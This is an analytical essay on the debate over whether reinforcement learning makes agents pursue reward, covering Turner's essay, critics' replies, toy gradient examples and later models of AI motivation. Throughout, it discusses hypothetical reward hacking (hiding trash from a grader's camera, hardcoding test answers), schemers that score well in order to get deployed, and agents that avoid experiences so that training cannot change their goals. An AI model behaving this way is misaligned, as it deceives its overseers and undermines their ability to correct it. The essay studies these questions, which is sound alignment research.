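Turner's evidence that other researchers had not already understood the point comes mostly from private conversations. He asked a senior researcher what a particular training scenario would produce, and the researcher explicitly made the mistake and later acknowledged it. Another respected researcher seemed to make the same mistake some time after discussing the essay with him. Turner said he explained the point weekly. Outsiders can't check any of this, and someone looking for a mistake will probably find it more often than others do. He might have persuaded the critics more easily by marking the errors in published arguments. He considered doing this with a recent post by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but decided to offer a new way of thinking instead, partly because he expected people to get defensive.

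Turner offered one public example, which Ngo disputed. *Reward is Enough*, co-written by Richard Sutton, a co-author of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, proposes that maximizing reward is enough to produce most of the abilities we associate with intelligence. Turner thought this was so obviously wrong that specialists would have objected if they understood his point, but he searched for 15 minutes and found no one who had. Ngo quoted the paper's summary and replied that reward can be enough to drive intelligent behaviour whether or not the resulting policy pursues reward. He compared Turner to someone who learns that humans don't pursue genetic fitness and concludes that biologists are wrong to say that evolution optimizes for it.

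Turner reread the paper, found he had misunderstood part of it, and provisionally retracted his comment. He also admitted that he had not been trying hard enough to read other people charitably. He still thought Sutton and his co-authors had missed the key points. But the lack of objections no longer showed much, because nobody would have had reason to object if the paper didn't make the mistake.

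Ngo thought Turner was attacking a straw man in one place. Turner's essay originally said that reward does not "magically" create thoughts about reward and reinforce them. Ngo objected that a sufficiently intelligent policy would think about reward anyway, because it understood machine learning and its own situation. Turner agreed, explained that he had meant the whole sequence from having such thoughts to reinforcing them, and changed "magically" to "automatically".

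Turner and Ngo also had different standards for whether a researcher understood the point. Turner suggested that Ngo might count researchers as understanding it if they would admit it when pressed. Turner wanted them to stop regularly saying things that contradict it. Most of the field could meet Ngo's standard, including many people who would fail Turner's.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whom both sides counted as someone who understood the point, took a position in between. He agreed with Turner that he often found himself explaining that reward may not be the optimization target. But he thought the people he explained it to already understood the point, and that it "mostly hasn't propagated into some parts of their other reasoning about alignment". He was less convinced that it was wrong to call reward a base objective, though he expected he might agree once he understood what Turner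 meant.

About five years after Shah co-wrote a blog post for machine-learning researchers, someone in a LessWrong discussion quoted a line from it: "AI systems trained with reinforcement learning only optimize features specified in the reward function". Turner called the passage incorrect and said it would reliably lead people to false beliefs. Shah conceded that it was not literally true but defended it as reasonable shorthand. He thought he had probably understood the point when he wrote the post, and was confident that he understood it by late 2021, when he was working on goal misgeneralization. In goal misgeneralization, a policy keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. To build nearly every example, his team had to predict how reward would fail to be the target.

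This case counts against one of Turner's inferences. Turner had thought it unlikely that most alignment researchers understood his point while regularly writing things that suggested otherwise. Yet he told Shah that he was more persuaded that Shah had understood it back then than he was about nearly anyone else on the site. If Shah did understand it, a misleading sentence is rather weak evidence about what its author believes.

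But Shah's testimony also supports Turner. Shah doubted that the sentence would mislead machine-learning researchers, but he thought this more likely than he had a year earlier, because he had seen Turner press some of them on the point and they were slower to understand it than he expected. This is better evidence than Turner's own anecdotes because Shah was defending the sentence.

Van Merwijk drew a different lesson from the repeated corrections. Person A explains an idea, and person B doesn't understand it. B works the idea out alone, writes a new explanation, and concludes that A's explanation lacked the insight. Then person C doesn't understand B's explanation. Van Merwijk thought Turner was probably B. If people kept making the mistake after Turner had explained it, his explanation had failed too.

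Of the critics, van Merwijk said most firmly that the point was already in print, but his own experience supports Turner's side more than he seemed to notice. He too had spent years correcting people, telling them not to expect agents to seize their reward signal unless training gave them the option. He had expected readers of the 2019 paper to see this, but many hadn't.

### A reader who needed the essay

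Olli Järviniemi's review is a fairly clear example of what the essay added. Järviniemi first learned about the problem of learned goals from the 2019 paper and popular accounts of it. He could repeat terms like "base optimizer" and "mesa-optimizer", but he was confused. "Some months later I read this post and then it clicked", he wrote. He thought it helped that the essay avoided the technical terms and replaced "reward" with "cognition-updater". He also said he had made the mistakes the essay describes, in response to anyone who doubted that people really make them.

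Järviniemi's review praised the essay partly for explaining an existing idea better. Van Merwijk had said something similar, but not as praise. Järviniemi most valued the essay's refutation of the view that reward is the target by definition or by design. He had some sympathy for critics who thought the essay went too far, and for those who thought reward maximization deserved special attention as a hypothesis, but he didn't think either objection undermined its basic point. He is only one reader, but his example shows that someone can know the 2019 vocabulary, miss the definitional reading, and learn it from Turner without agreeing with him on everything else.

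Turner's view of how new his points were shifted somewhat. After rereading *Utility ≠ Reward*, he said he was "pleasantly surprised by its treatment, as well as the hedges", and thought it more likely that at least some people had understood these points, though he had become more pessimistic for other reasons. In a later retrospective, he called *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* the most important post he had written in 2022 and wished he had stated its key lessons more plainly.

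Turner still claimed to have contributed something new. In another thread, he wrote that before the essay, people mostly thought of reinforcement learning as a sieve that lets through the policies that score well and holds back the rest. He said few had suggested that a policy's reasons for taking a rewarded action control how it will behave in new situations. One reader objected that well before 2022, researchers had been discussing policies that earn reward for the wrong reasons. Another replied that Turner's ideas differ from the forum's usual views much more as a group than individually.

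The second reader's description fits the earlier texts well. The 2019 account of deception already depends on why a system behaves well, since training strengthens the deceptive plan along with the good behaviour. Turner applied the same reasoning to ordinary cases. If a robot is thinking about trash when it earns its reward, he expects training to make it care about trash. Thinking of training as a sieve gives no reason to expect this, because the floor robot and the signal robot both pass through it.

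## Does training favour policies that aim at reward?

According to the selection argument, training is bound to produce policies that aim at the score because it makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This argument is the main reason to doubt both bold readings: that reward is not usually a policy's main goal, and that training is unlikely to produce reward-seeking to any important degree. Turner answers it in three ways in *Reward is not the optimization target*.

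Turner thinks training changes a network most easily by building on concepts it already uses. Someone who runs from wolves and then meets a frightening bear, for example, can learn to run from large furry animals in general. He applies this to the objection that an early trash robot could think "putting trash away will lead to reward", and that training would strengthen this thought. Turner asks why the robot wouldn't think instead that putting trash away will make the wall blue, if it happens to work in a blue room. Nothing in a new network favours thoughts about reward over thoughts about the wall. This answer works well for a network that starts from random numbers, but less well for a language model already trained on text about graders.

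Turner also argues that selection doesn't single out reward. Suppose an agent earns reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Then selecting for earning reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Nothing in the training results gives an agent that wants reward an advantage over one that wants the goal.

Turner's last answer is about agents that already have goals. A trash robot that knows what its button does has a reason not to press it, because pressing it would lead the robot to press it more in future and put away less trash. Turner expects most goals to give an agent this reason to avoid becoming a reward-seeker, and he expects agents to acquire such a goal before they could become reward-seekers. He advises the robot's designers to keep the button out of reach until the robot can foresee these effects.

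### Paul Christiano's objection

Besides granting that trained policies probably don't purely optimize anything, Christiano accepted that gradient descent "won't find optimal policies". But Turner had written that he knew of no good mechanistic story for AIs that mainly optimize reward (the essay now says "tight" instead of "good"). Christiano thought this was wrong, and his comment contains a story of that kind:

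1. Deep reinforcement learning usually uses gradient descent to find policies that earn a lot of reward.
2. Reward and task completion differ in practice, unless the designers take "extraordinary pains" to make the reward signal perfect.
3. A system that understands the world well can predict where they differ. A policy of choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will therefore tend to outscore a policy of trying to complete the task.
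4. If one policy scores better than another, that is a strong prima facie reason to expect gradient descent to find it.

He added that this isn't a theorem and that it applies equally to small fragments of policies. The second step is the important one because it is incompatible with the coincidence that Turner's red-goal example depends on.

Another commenter, trying to explain Turner's view to Christiano, described the problem as an "identifiability gap". Many ways of thinking are compatible with the same reward, so a prediction that training will produce reward-seeking needs a further reason. This is correct if those ways of thinking really do earn the same reward, but Christiano's reason for the prediction is that they don't.

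Turner replied that Christiano had explained why an outcome should happen without tracing the causes that would produce it. He gave the example of a network in a maze. To move right when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there, the network has to compute something about the maze's layout. It doesn't need to compute the value of the memory register that holds the reward. But the reward in this maze depends only on reaching the exit. If the grader sometimes rewarded something else, a network would need to represent something about those cases to earn the full reward, and this could well include something about the grader.

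Christiano also asked how GPT-3, an early large language model, could have come to think about the meanings of words if it began with statistical associations between them and training can only build on thoughts that are already there. Turner first answered that a language model in training gets an exact correction towards the right next word, while a reinforcement learner only learns from the actions it took. But objections like Christiano's led him to correct the essay in November 2022, and the correction weakened his first answer to the selection argument more than the other two.

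### Evolution as a counterexample

Turner's best-known reply to the selection argument is that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about evolution. Evolution selected organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of their genes they and their relatives leave behind, but it did not produce organisms that aim at this. So selecting for X doesn't imply getting something that optimizes X. Turner added that the selection argument would be too weak on its own even if reinforcement learning did produce reward optimizers.

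Christiano answered that people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would make it stronger. He also didn't see how the example supported any of the particular failures that Turner attributed to gradient descent. (The two also disagreed about how much of human motivation comes from reinforcement learning at all.)

Turner is right logically, since one counterexample is enough to show that an inference is invalid. But Christiano had offered a reason to expect reward-seeking, not a proof of it, and a single case is weak evidence of how often the inference fails. The case is also unusual, because our ancestors didn't know that genes existed and so could not have aimed at copying them, whereas a language model has read a great deal about tests and scores.

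In a related discussion, a commenter arguing Turner's side told a story about a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows no biology. The gunsmith reasons that wolves with sniper rifles would be far fitter than wolves without them, and concludes that wolves will eventually develop rifles. Rifles would help wolves, but no series of mutations leads to them. The story shows why an advantage alone is not enough reason to expect a trait to develop. Whether it applies to reward-seeking depends on how much the policy would have to change. Unlike a wolf, which has none of the parts of a rifle, a model that can already predict what a grader will like has most of what it needs to seek reward.

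The same commenter guessed a 2 to 5% chance that agents would make decisions mainly on the basis of something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they would value reward for its own sake at least somewhat. The first estimate fits the reading that reward won't be agents' main goal, but the second fits badly with the reading that agents are unlikely to learn to value reward, even though the commenter distrusts selection arguments.

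### Thirty mistakes in a thousand episodes

Christiano thought his argument didn't require exploration (the agent stumbling on something unusual), because reward and task completion differ even in ordinary behaviour. Turner thought exploration was central. Each is partly right, as the following invented example shows.

Suppose a trash robot goes through 1,000 episodes, and its grader makes a mistake in 30 of them. In the other 970, binning the trash earns a reward of 1. In the 30 mistaken episodes, binning it earns 0, and hiding it behind the bin, out of the camera's view, earns 1. A robot that always bins the trash earns 970 in total. A robot that always predicts the grader correctly, and picks the action it will reward, earns 1,000, so Christiano's third step holds.

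The robot hides the trash in a mistaken episode with probability p = sigmoid(θ), as before. Its expected reward in that episode is p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀, where r₁ is the reward for hiding the trash and r₀ the reward for binning it. The gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀), and here r₁ − r₀ is 1.

| Probability of hiding the trash | Expected number of times in 30 mistaken episodes | Chance that it happens at least once | Expected gradient per mistaken episode |
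|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 96% | 0.09 |

The gradient is positive in both rows, which supports Christiano, but it is about 90 times larger in the second. In the mistaken episodes, nothing pushes the robot back towards the bin. An algorithm that could compute the exact gradient would eventually teach the robot to hide the trash, as long as its starting probability of doing so was above zero.

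But the algorithm only has samples. If the robot starts with a 0.001 probability of hiding the trash, in 97 runs out of 100 it never does so in a mistaken episode, and without a baseline the mistaken episodes in those runs don't change the policy. With a baseline, the zero rewards would make the robot a little less likely to bin the trash, but a realistic network would spread the lost probability over all the alternatives, most of them useless. So Turner is right that a policy can finish training without finding a higher-reward behaviour. This protection weakens as training gets longer. In a million episodes with the same error rate, a robot that stayed at 0.001 would hide the trash in about 30 mistaken episodes.

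The table also describes an action without identifying the motive behind it. A robot that learns to hide trash might have learned to predict what the grader will reward, or only a habit that starts whenever something blocks the camera. The habit earns just as much reward if all 30 of the grader's mistakes are of the same kind. But if they are of 30 different kinds, the robot would need 30 habits and would have only one episode to learn each, while a general policy of predicting the grader would cover them all. Christiano's argument is therefore much stronger for a grader that makes many kinds of mistake than for one that repeats the same mistake.

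### Can an agent protect the goals it already has?

Steve Byrnes defended a milder version of Turner's position. If reward coincides with task completion in the first few examples an agent meets, the agent might come to want the task done, reward, or both, and Byrnes thought it hard to predict which. If it mainly wants the task done, and by then understands its situation, it may deliberately avoid cases where the two differ, as people avoid addictive drugs. A goal other than reward could therefore be stable even if the reward signal is imperfect. Richard Ngo agreed that incomplete exploration could leave agents with goals other than reward.

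Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, found this plausible only if reward nearly always matches the task and the exceptions are dramatic, such as seizing control of the reward. If people rate the AI's work, however, the AI can almost always do slightly better by reasoning about which action will get the highest rating. Reward and task then differ slightly in almost every situation, so the AI can't avoid the situations where they differ.

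Suppose the 30 points of extra reward in the example come as 0.03 in each of the 1,000 episodes instead of 1 in each of 30. The total expected gradient is the same. But a robot that tries the grader-pleasing action with probability 0.001 now does so about once, instead of 0.03 times, and it can't avoid the opportunity in any episode. Training still might not find the behaviour, because a single gain of 0.03 would be easy to miss among noisy ratings. Byrnes accepted Finnveden's point "other things equal", but thought other things might not be equal. For example, regularization, which penalizes complexity during training, could favour a policy that earns slightly less.

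Turner had offered Christiano a more extreme example. Training has rewarded an agent with 1 for each raspberry it gets. The agent then faces a maze with a blueberry at the end that carries a reward of 100. It understands that if it gets the blueberry, training will make it pursue blueberries and it will get fewer raspberries. So it never enters the maze, and training never updates it towards blueberries.

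The agent would have to do more than prefer raspberries: it would have to keep its chance of going for the blueberry close to zero for as long as training lasts. If that chance is 0.01, then θ is about −4.6. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, one blueberry adds 100 × 0.99 = 99 to θ, and from then on the agent goes for the blueberry practically every time. PPO might need several visits, because it limits how far a batch of data can move the policy. Even at a probability of 0.001, the agent would visit the blueberry once in 1,000 episodes on average.

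Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who commented on the essay, objected to the example for a different reason. An agent that can predict how a blueberry would change it can also predict the reward, and Cannell thought any sensible agent with such a model would go and get that reward. He called Turner's mixture of abilities "bizarre" and bet that EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model, would take the blueberry.

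Cannell is probably right about EfficientZero, because its designers built it to plan for predicted reward. As a general rebuttal, though, the argument assumes what it needs to prove, which is that an agent that can predict reward will plan for it. Turner's agent can predict reward but plans for raspberries, and it uses its knowledge of training to protect that plan. Turner replied that people noticed that vices lead to more vice long before they knew anything about reward circuits in the brain. He also said he had only meant to give one sufficient condition for training to miss the highest reward, and he didn't know how often it would hold.

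Another reader noticed that the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* seems to predict the opposite, that an agent that loves raspberries would collect the blueberry to keep training from changing that. A follow-up comment suggested that both predictions could be right, depending partly on the learning algorithm. If training selects whole policies, a policy avoids being replaced by earning as much reward as possible, but if training strengthens particular tendencies within a policy, the agent should earn reward only for doing things it already values. In either case the agent is reasoning about its own training, and if it collects blueberries to protect its goals, it is seeking reward as a means to that end.

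Even an agent with good goals may have learned to experiment. Turner endorsed a story in which people train an agent on human approval. The agent becomes honest, realizes that tricking people would also earn approval, and avoids tricking them so that training won't make it deceptive. Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, doubted this because a complicated environment should also reward trying new things in case they are good. Turner expected agents to refine this tendency, so that they try new things except those likely to corrupt their values. He compared it to his own curiosity, which extends to mathematics and art but not to crime.

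Charlie Steiner, another commenter, proposed a way to turn part of the dispute into a bet. An agent lives in a simple grid and does an easy task near its starting point. Later, far away in the grid, an automatic system sets some buttons, and their pattern determines the reward. In 99% of episodes the pattern matches whether the agent did the task, and in 1% it is random. Steiner expected an ordinary gradient-trained agent to learn the task but never learn to work the buttons, as long as pressing them at random usually led to very bad reward. If random presses did little harm to reward, he expected a sizeable fraction of agents to start pressing the buttons and gradually learn to set them well. Turner said these sounded somewhat like predictions he would make.

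### An agent that can see its reward

In most of these examples the agent has to infer what reward is, but Wei Dai offered Turner a story in which the designers feed the reward to the agent as one of its inputs. The agent is curious and notices that this number goes up and down with its own behaviour. Later it considers deliberately trying to increase the number, and decides that this would be bad. But a slightly different agent that decided it would be good would earn more reward, so there seems to be a gradient towards maximizing reward. Dai thought this was likely enough to deserve attention, but not guaranteed.

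Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope denied that there is a gradient toward trying for reward. He argued that the training algorithm can't detect that an untried answer would get more reward, so if the agent never tries answering "good", no gradient points toward that answer. Matthew Gray, who posts as Vaniver, thought this was a mathematical mistake. If some parameter of the network controls how hard it tries for reward, then raising that parameter would raise expected reward, and the gradient should reflect that.

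If the trash robot has an input x for its own prediction of how much more reward it will get from binning the trash than from leaving it, Williams's rule changes the weight on that input in proportion to x. The weight can grow even from zero, as the weight for the blue wall did, but only if the network computes such a prediction. Otherwise x is always 0 and the weight never changes. So Vaniver is right that a gradient can exist before the agent has ever acted for the sake of reward. Pope is right about particular actions, since a sample of experience contains no information about the reward for an action that nobody tried. In terms of the table, the expected gradient may be 0.001 while the sampled one is exactly zero.

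Turner objected to Vaniver that an agent might learn other habits before it learns to seek reward. If it already grabs and licks every lollipop it sees, it already gets the reward for lollipops, and a new motive to seek reward would add almost nothing. The trash robot's updates also shrink once it nearly always bins trash, but this guards against a reward-seeking motive only where the robot's habits already get it reward. In the 30 mistaken episodes it gets none, so a reward-seeking motive could still increase its reward.

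Their positions moved closer together. Vaniver accepted that competition from earlier habits was a real obstacle to reward-seeking, but thought it depended heavily on circumstances, and expected that someone could design a training schedule that encouraged caring about reward. Turner said he mostly doubted that the machinery for reward-seeking would be present at the start. If it were, he expected training to give it substantial influence, though he was very uncertain. Their remaining disagreement was largely about what a network contains when reinforcement learning begins. Turner's doubt is reasonable for a network that starts from random numbers, but much harder to maintain for a language model that can already reason about what a grader wants.

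### Which motivations score highest?

The 2022 exchange mostly compared two kinds of policy, one that aims at reward and one that aims at completing the task. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), by Alex Mallen, considers more kinds. It treats an AI as a mixture of cognitive patterns (computations that influence what the AI does) and assumes that a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Biases unrelated to reward also affect which patterns survive.

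Mallen's main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates its answers. To predict how well a motivation would fare, one asks what an AI with that motivation would do, and whether those actions would increase the motivation's influence on the AI that the company deploys.

An AI might want the reward number in the log files to be high. If its best way to raise that number is to pass tests, training strengthens this motivation. If it can edit the log without changing the number that the training algorithm uses, the edit earns it no reward in training. So an AI that wants something very close to reward can lose its advantage in training when it gets better at obtaining that thing.

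Three families of motivation do as well as possible in the model:

- Reward-seekers and their close relatives want reward itself, or want influence over the deployed AI.
- Schemers want something that comes after training, such as power in the long run, and score well in order to get deployed.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower drives that together earn the highest reward, such as a drive to pass tests when writing code and a drive to please the reward model elsewhere.

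The signal robot belongs to the first family. The approval robot resembles a schemer because it wants a high score for the sake of what happens to it afterwards. A habit robot with the right habits is a kludge. The floor robot, which has the motivation its designers intended, is missing from the list because it loses reward whenever the grader makes a mistake.

Christiano was therefore right that imperfect rewards put the intended goal at a disadvantage, but it doesn't follow that the policy will aim at reward. A floor robot with one extra habit for blocked cameras could earn the full 1,000. Mallen mentions the possibility that minor unintended drives might make up the reward that an intended motivation misses. The selection argument favours neither this floor robot nor the signal robot. Turner's answer about correlates still holds if a collection of goals and habits replaces the single goal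 that always accompanied reward.

Training may favour a general motive, such as reward-seeking, over a collection of habits. If an AI has no drive suited to a new training environment but knows what would score well there, a general motive earns reward at once, and training strengthens it. Mallen compares this to how language models learn general patterns instead of memorizing texts. But if developers use only a few reward functions, one drive for each might be enough.

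The biases favour different motives. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than many specific ones. A network that acts from habit is faster, because it doesn't have to reason about reward first. There are many more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which might favour schemers over reward-seekers. Mallen doesn't put numbers on any of these biases, so his model doesn't predict how often training will produce reward-seekers, but it does predict that behaviour will usually earn less than the maximum reward. Many current models probably never learned certain hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them during training.

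A reward for the wrong behaviour can also change what an AI believes instead of what it wants. Suppose an AI that wants to help its developers loses reward because it won't hardcode the answer to a faulty test. Training might teach it that the developers want hardcoded answers. It would then score as well as a reward-seeker on such tests. If the developers convinced it that they didn't want hardcoding, it would presumably stop.

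Developers also select which models to deploy. They might credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A strict reward-seeker would accept, and the developers would then know not to deploy it. A schemer that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse. So when selection includes tests like this, strict reward-seekers no longer do as well as possible, though some agents that pursue reward as a means may do better than before.

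The behavioral selection model predicts little if early accidents decide which motivations an AI ends up with. For example, an AI might get caught at a crude hack a few times, stop trying hacks of that kind, and never discover a subtle version that would have earned reward. Mallen finds this somewhat plausible, and it is close to Turner's original picture. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a 2026 post from the research group Geodesic, describes a related "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution an AI learns can depend significantly on the strategies it happens to explore first. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (May 2026), Mallen also regretted not making it clearer that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations".

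### Does variety in training make a difference?

*Physics of RL* (March 2026) turns the argument for general motives into equations. It defines a reward-seeker loosely as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward, for whatever reason, across many environments, and acts on this reasoning. It sorts every attempt at a task into two classes, those with such reasoning and those without. The expected reward in one environment is then

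J = p·s + (1 − p)·l

Here p is the probability that the model reasons about reward. The reward-seeking skill s is the average reward when it does, and the local skill l is the average reward when it doesn't. The skill gap is s − l. During training, p, s and l all change. The pressure on p is proportional to p(1 − p)(s − l), the same expression as in the example of the 30 mistakes. Each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it.

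This last assumption makes it hard for reward-seeking to start. Suppose p is 0.01, s is 0.6, l is 0.4, and everything learns at the same basic speed. The pressure on p is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002. The pressure on the local skill is 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.24, which is 120 times as large. The local skill catches up while p is still about 0.01, and from then on the model has nothing to gain by reasoning about reward, as in Turner's lollipop argument.

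Training in several environments can reverse the result. If learning to reason about reward in one environment makes the model more likely to do so in the others, the pressures on p add up. Local skills may not carry over. In a simplified version of the numbers above, where reasoning about reward carries over completely, local skills don't carry over at all, and s stays at 0.6, it takes a little over 300 environments for reward-seeking to take over before the local skills catch up. If p starts at 0.001 instead, it takes a little over 3,000.

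*Physics of RL* finds the same kind of relationship in its own cases. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it dominates, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern also held in simulations with up to 10,000 different environments, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the local skills. The number of environments at which reward-seeking begins to dominate means little, because the post rescaled the simulations to make that number convenient. Neither its figures nor 300 and 3,000 are therefore forecasts about real models.

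The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model treats reward-seeking as all or nothing, and it assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a policy that does think about reward. The post says this second assumption is probably unrealistic. Dropping it would make reward-seeking easier to reach, since a reward-seeker that cleans floors can use what the habit robot knows about cleaning. One commenter wanted the model to include a penalty for each skill. If reasoning about reward only works on top of a good local skill, a network might do better to improve that skill and skip the reasoning. The post proposes testing the model by giving language models known skill gaps, training them in one environment and then in several, and measuring what carries over.

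The same commenter pointed out that usefulness in many environments can't distinguish reward-seeking from other skills, because arithmetic is useful in many environments too. The equations would be the same if p were the probability that the model stops to ask what the user wanted. This habit might carry over to new environments just as well as asking what the grader will reward, and it would earn the same reward except where the grader makes mistakes. If the grader makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 episodes, the skill gap between the two habits is 0.03.

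## Does the answer depend on the learning algorithm?

The arguments about selection concern algorithms like REINFORCE, which use reward only to update the policy. Other algorithms also choose actions using reward or predictions of it. Turner grants that reward is the target of some of these algorithms, and his critics think these exceptions include most of the agents worth worrying about.

### Planning for reward

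Value iteration is the table-based method behind Turner's agent that crosses the world for a drug. Suppose the drug brings a reward of 100 and is 20 steps away, and the designers discount rewards by 10% for each step of delay. After 20 rounds of the calculation, the drug's value has passed back to the agent's present situation, where it comes to 100 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12. An agent that has to choose between the drug and an immediate reward of 1 will set off. (If the drug were 44 steps away, its value would come to just under 1, and the agent would stay at home.)

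AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computable world that fits its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Turner writes in *Reward is not the optimization target* that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward function is something like a constant.

Neither a value iteration agent nor AIXI has to learn to care about reward, because reward is already part of the rule that picks its actions. Turner thinks neither exception matters in practice. He doubts that real agents can explore enough for value iteration's guarantees to hold, and he calls even a computable version of AIXI "a bad way to spend compute".

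Many practical algorithms fall somewhere in between. Q-learning, for example, trains a network to predict how much future reward each action will bring, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Suppose a trash robot trained this way has learned to predict a reward of 1 for binning trash. It has never pressed the reward button, so its prediction for pressing it is an untrained guess, say 0.2. The robot therefore bins the trash, even though it was built to pursue predicted reward. If the network generalizes well enough to predict that pressing the button brings reward no matter who presses it, the prediction rises and the robot may go for the button. So an agent that chooses actions by predicted reward won't necessarily seize its reward signal, because doing so also requires an accurate prediction for an action it has never tried.

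### The note of September 2023

Turner originally thought the essay's argument about whether trained agents will value reward applied broadly. He had started from model-free methods and considered a few model-based ones, and he wrote that "the key lessons apply to the general case". He still expected the setup to strongly affect which values an agent develops. He thought his other claim, that a reward function doesn't specify preferences, should hold for any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates. He also left open the possibility that some algorithm could reliably train reward optimizers.

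Turner narrowed the essay's scope after an argument with Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI. Branwen wrote that a deep reinforcement learning agent "only wants to maximize reward", and later asked in what sense a tree search, which works through possible sequences of moves, does not optimize reward. Turner replied, "These algorithms do optimize the reward." He then saw that the essay had never clearly stated which algorithms it was about, and added a note that it "addresses the model-free policy gradient setting".

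The essay still contains both the note and the sentence about the general case. They are compatible if the note describes what Turner argued for and the sentence describes what he guesses beyond that. A footnote in the version on his website supports this interpretation. In it, he says he expects to draw similar conclusions about model-based algorithms, and suspects that the key factor is how much of an agent's computation is search done at the moment of acting. So critics are right that his argument covers only policy gradients, though he expects something similar to hold more widely.

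Byrnes, one of the claim's more sympathetic readers, would have drawn the boundary in almost the opposite place from its author. In the 2022 comments, he said he would have framed the essay as being about a particular class of model-based algorithms, which includes the way people learn during their lives. Christiano replied that it would be "a huge caveat" if the essay applied neither to policy gradients nor to the model-based methods in practical use.

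Branwen later wrote that Turner's claim applies only to a "narrow (and largely obsolete)" class of agents that includes neither humans nor language models. This is wrong as a statement about training algorithms. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book about training language models on people's judgments of their answers, policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE popularized the method. But Turner's claim may still not apply to the systems that matter most in future. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees with the forecast that powerful AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents. In many ways, these agents would resemble MuZero, a 2019 game-playing program that plans with a learned model, more than language models.

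People also disagreed about which algorithms earlier writers had in mind. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of reinforcement learning. One commenter objected that PPO dates only from 2017, so earlier writers must have meant other algorithms. A defender of Turner answered that PPO is a modified version of REINFORCE, which was 22 years older than Bostrom's book, and that people who say future algorithms will be different have an excuse never to learn from current ones. Someone then pointed out that the book describes agents that gradually learn an evaluation function, not agents trained by REINFORCE. Another commenter found it understandable that people had expected advanced AI to be an explicit reward optimizer, because the most celebrated results of the mid-2010s came from systems such as AlphaGo, which search for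 actions that maximize a learned objective, even though developers later trained language models with policy gradients. That seems right to me, and it makes the older statements look less like a confusion about the word "reward" than Turner suggests.

### Does AlphaZero pursue reward?

In the same thread, Branwen mocked the slogan for treating AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, as an annoying exception. Turner replied that he didn't consider it an exception.

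AlphaZero has a network that estimates how good each position is. To choose a move, the program searches through possible continuations, uses the network to score the positions where the search stops, and passes these scores back to the moves it is considering. It receives reward only at the end of a game, for the result. Turner argued that training the network on reward and then searching with it doesn't make the whole system care about the reward signal. The system might pursue something that accompanied reward in the past, "like winning or capturing pieces or something stranger". He would agree that reward was the target if the system's performance came mostly from a search on the reward itself. But he noted elsewhere that AlphaZero still plays extremely well without the search.

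Branwen answered that a longer search corrects the network's estimates, because actual results replace them once the search reaches the ends of games. He regarded the network as a cache of answers that saves the search some work. He also pointed out that programs of this kind give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, to make the win safer, and take big risks when they are behind. A program would play this way if it pursued the probability of winning rather than captured pieces.

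This is good evidence that AlphaZero doesn't aim at capturing pieces, but Turner's list also included winning. AlphaZero earns reward only for winning. Its search covers only board positions, so it can't plan to have someone record a lost game as a win. Branwen is therefore right that AlphaZero aims at what its reward function rewards, but it doesn't follow that AlphaZero aims at the number the function sends to the training process.

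A trash robot could plan in either way. If it models only the floor and the bin, and scores each imagined future by how much trash ends up in the bin, it is a floor robot. If it also models the person's thumb, and scores futures by predicted button presses, it is a signal robot. Both robots are model-based, but their aims differ because their programmers based the score on different parts of the imagined future.

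### A slot machine with two arms

Branwen's stronger objection applies even to policy gradients. In October 2024, a LessWrong user asked when, if ever, reward is the optimization target, and Branwen answered that a model-free algorithm can train a network that contains a model-based learner. He credits his example to the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick.

Branwen gives the example of a slot machine whose left arm pays 1 and whose right arm pays 0. REINFORCE trains a simple network with no inputs to choose an arm, and the network learns always to choose the left. If the engineers then stop training and swap the payoffs, the network keeps choosing the left arm and earns nothing. Branwen agrees that reward is not this network's optimization target, so his example supports the definitional reading.

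Even if training resumes, the network is slow to recover. With the one-parameter update rule, a step size of 1, no baseline and a 99% chance of choosing the left arm, it would need about 165 pulls on average before it preferred the right one. Most of those pulls come before it first tries the right arm, because pulling the left arm now earns 0 and leaves those odds unchanged.

Now suppose the engineers use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. They feed it its past rewards, train it through many swaps, still with REINFORCE, and then freeze its weights. After the next swap, it picks the wrong arm a few times (Branwen says perhaps five) and then abruptly switches to the right one. Because its weights are frozen, the change must have happened in its memory. Branwen adds that if the network also had an input showing which arm gives the reward, it would learn to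 use that input and could switch without any failures.

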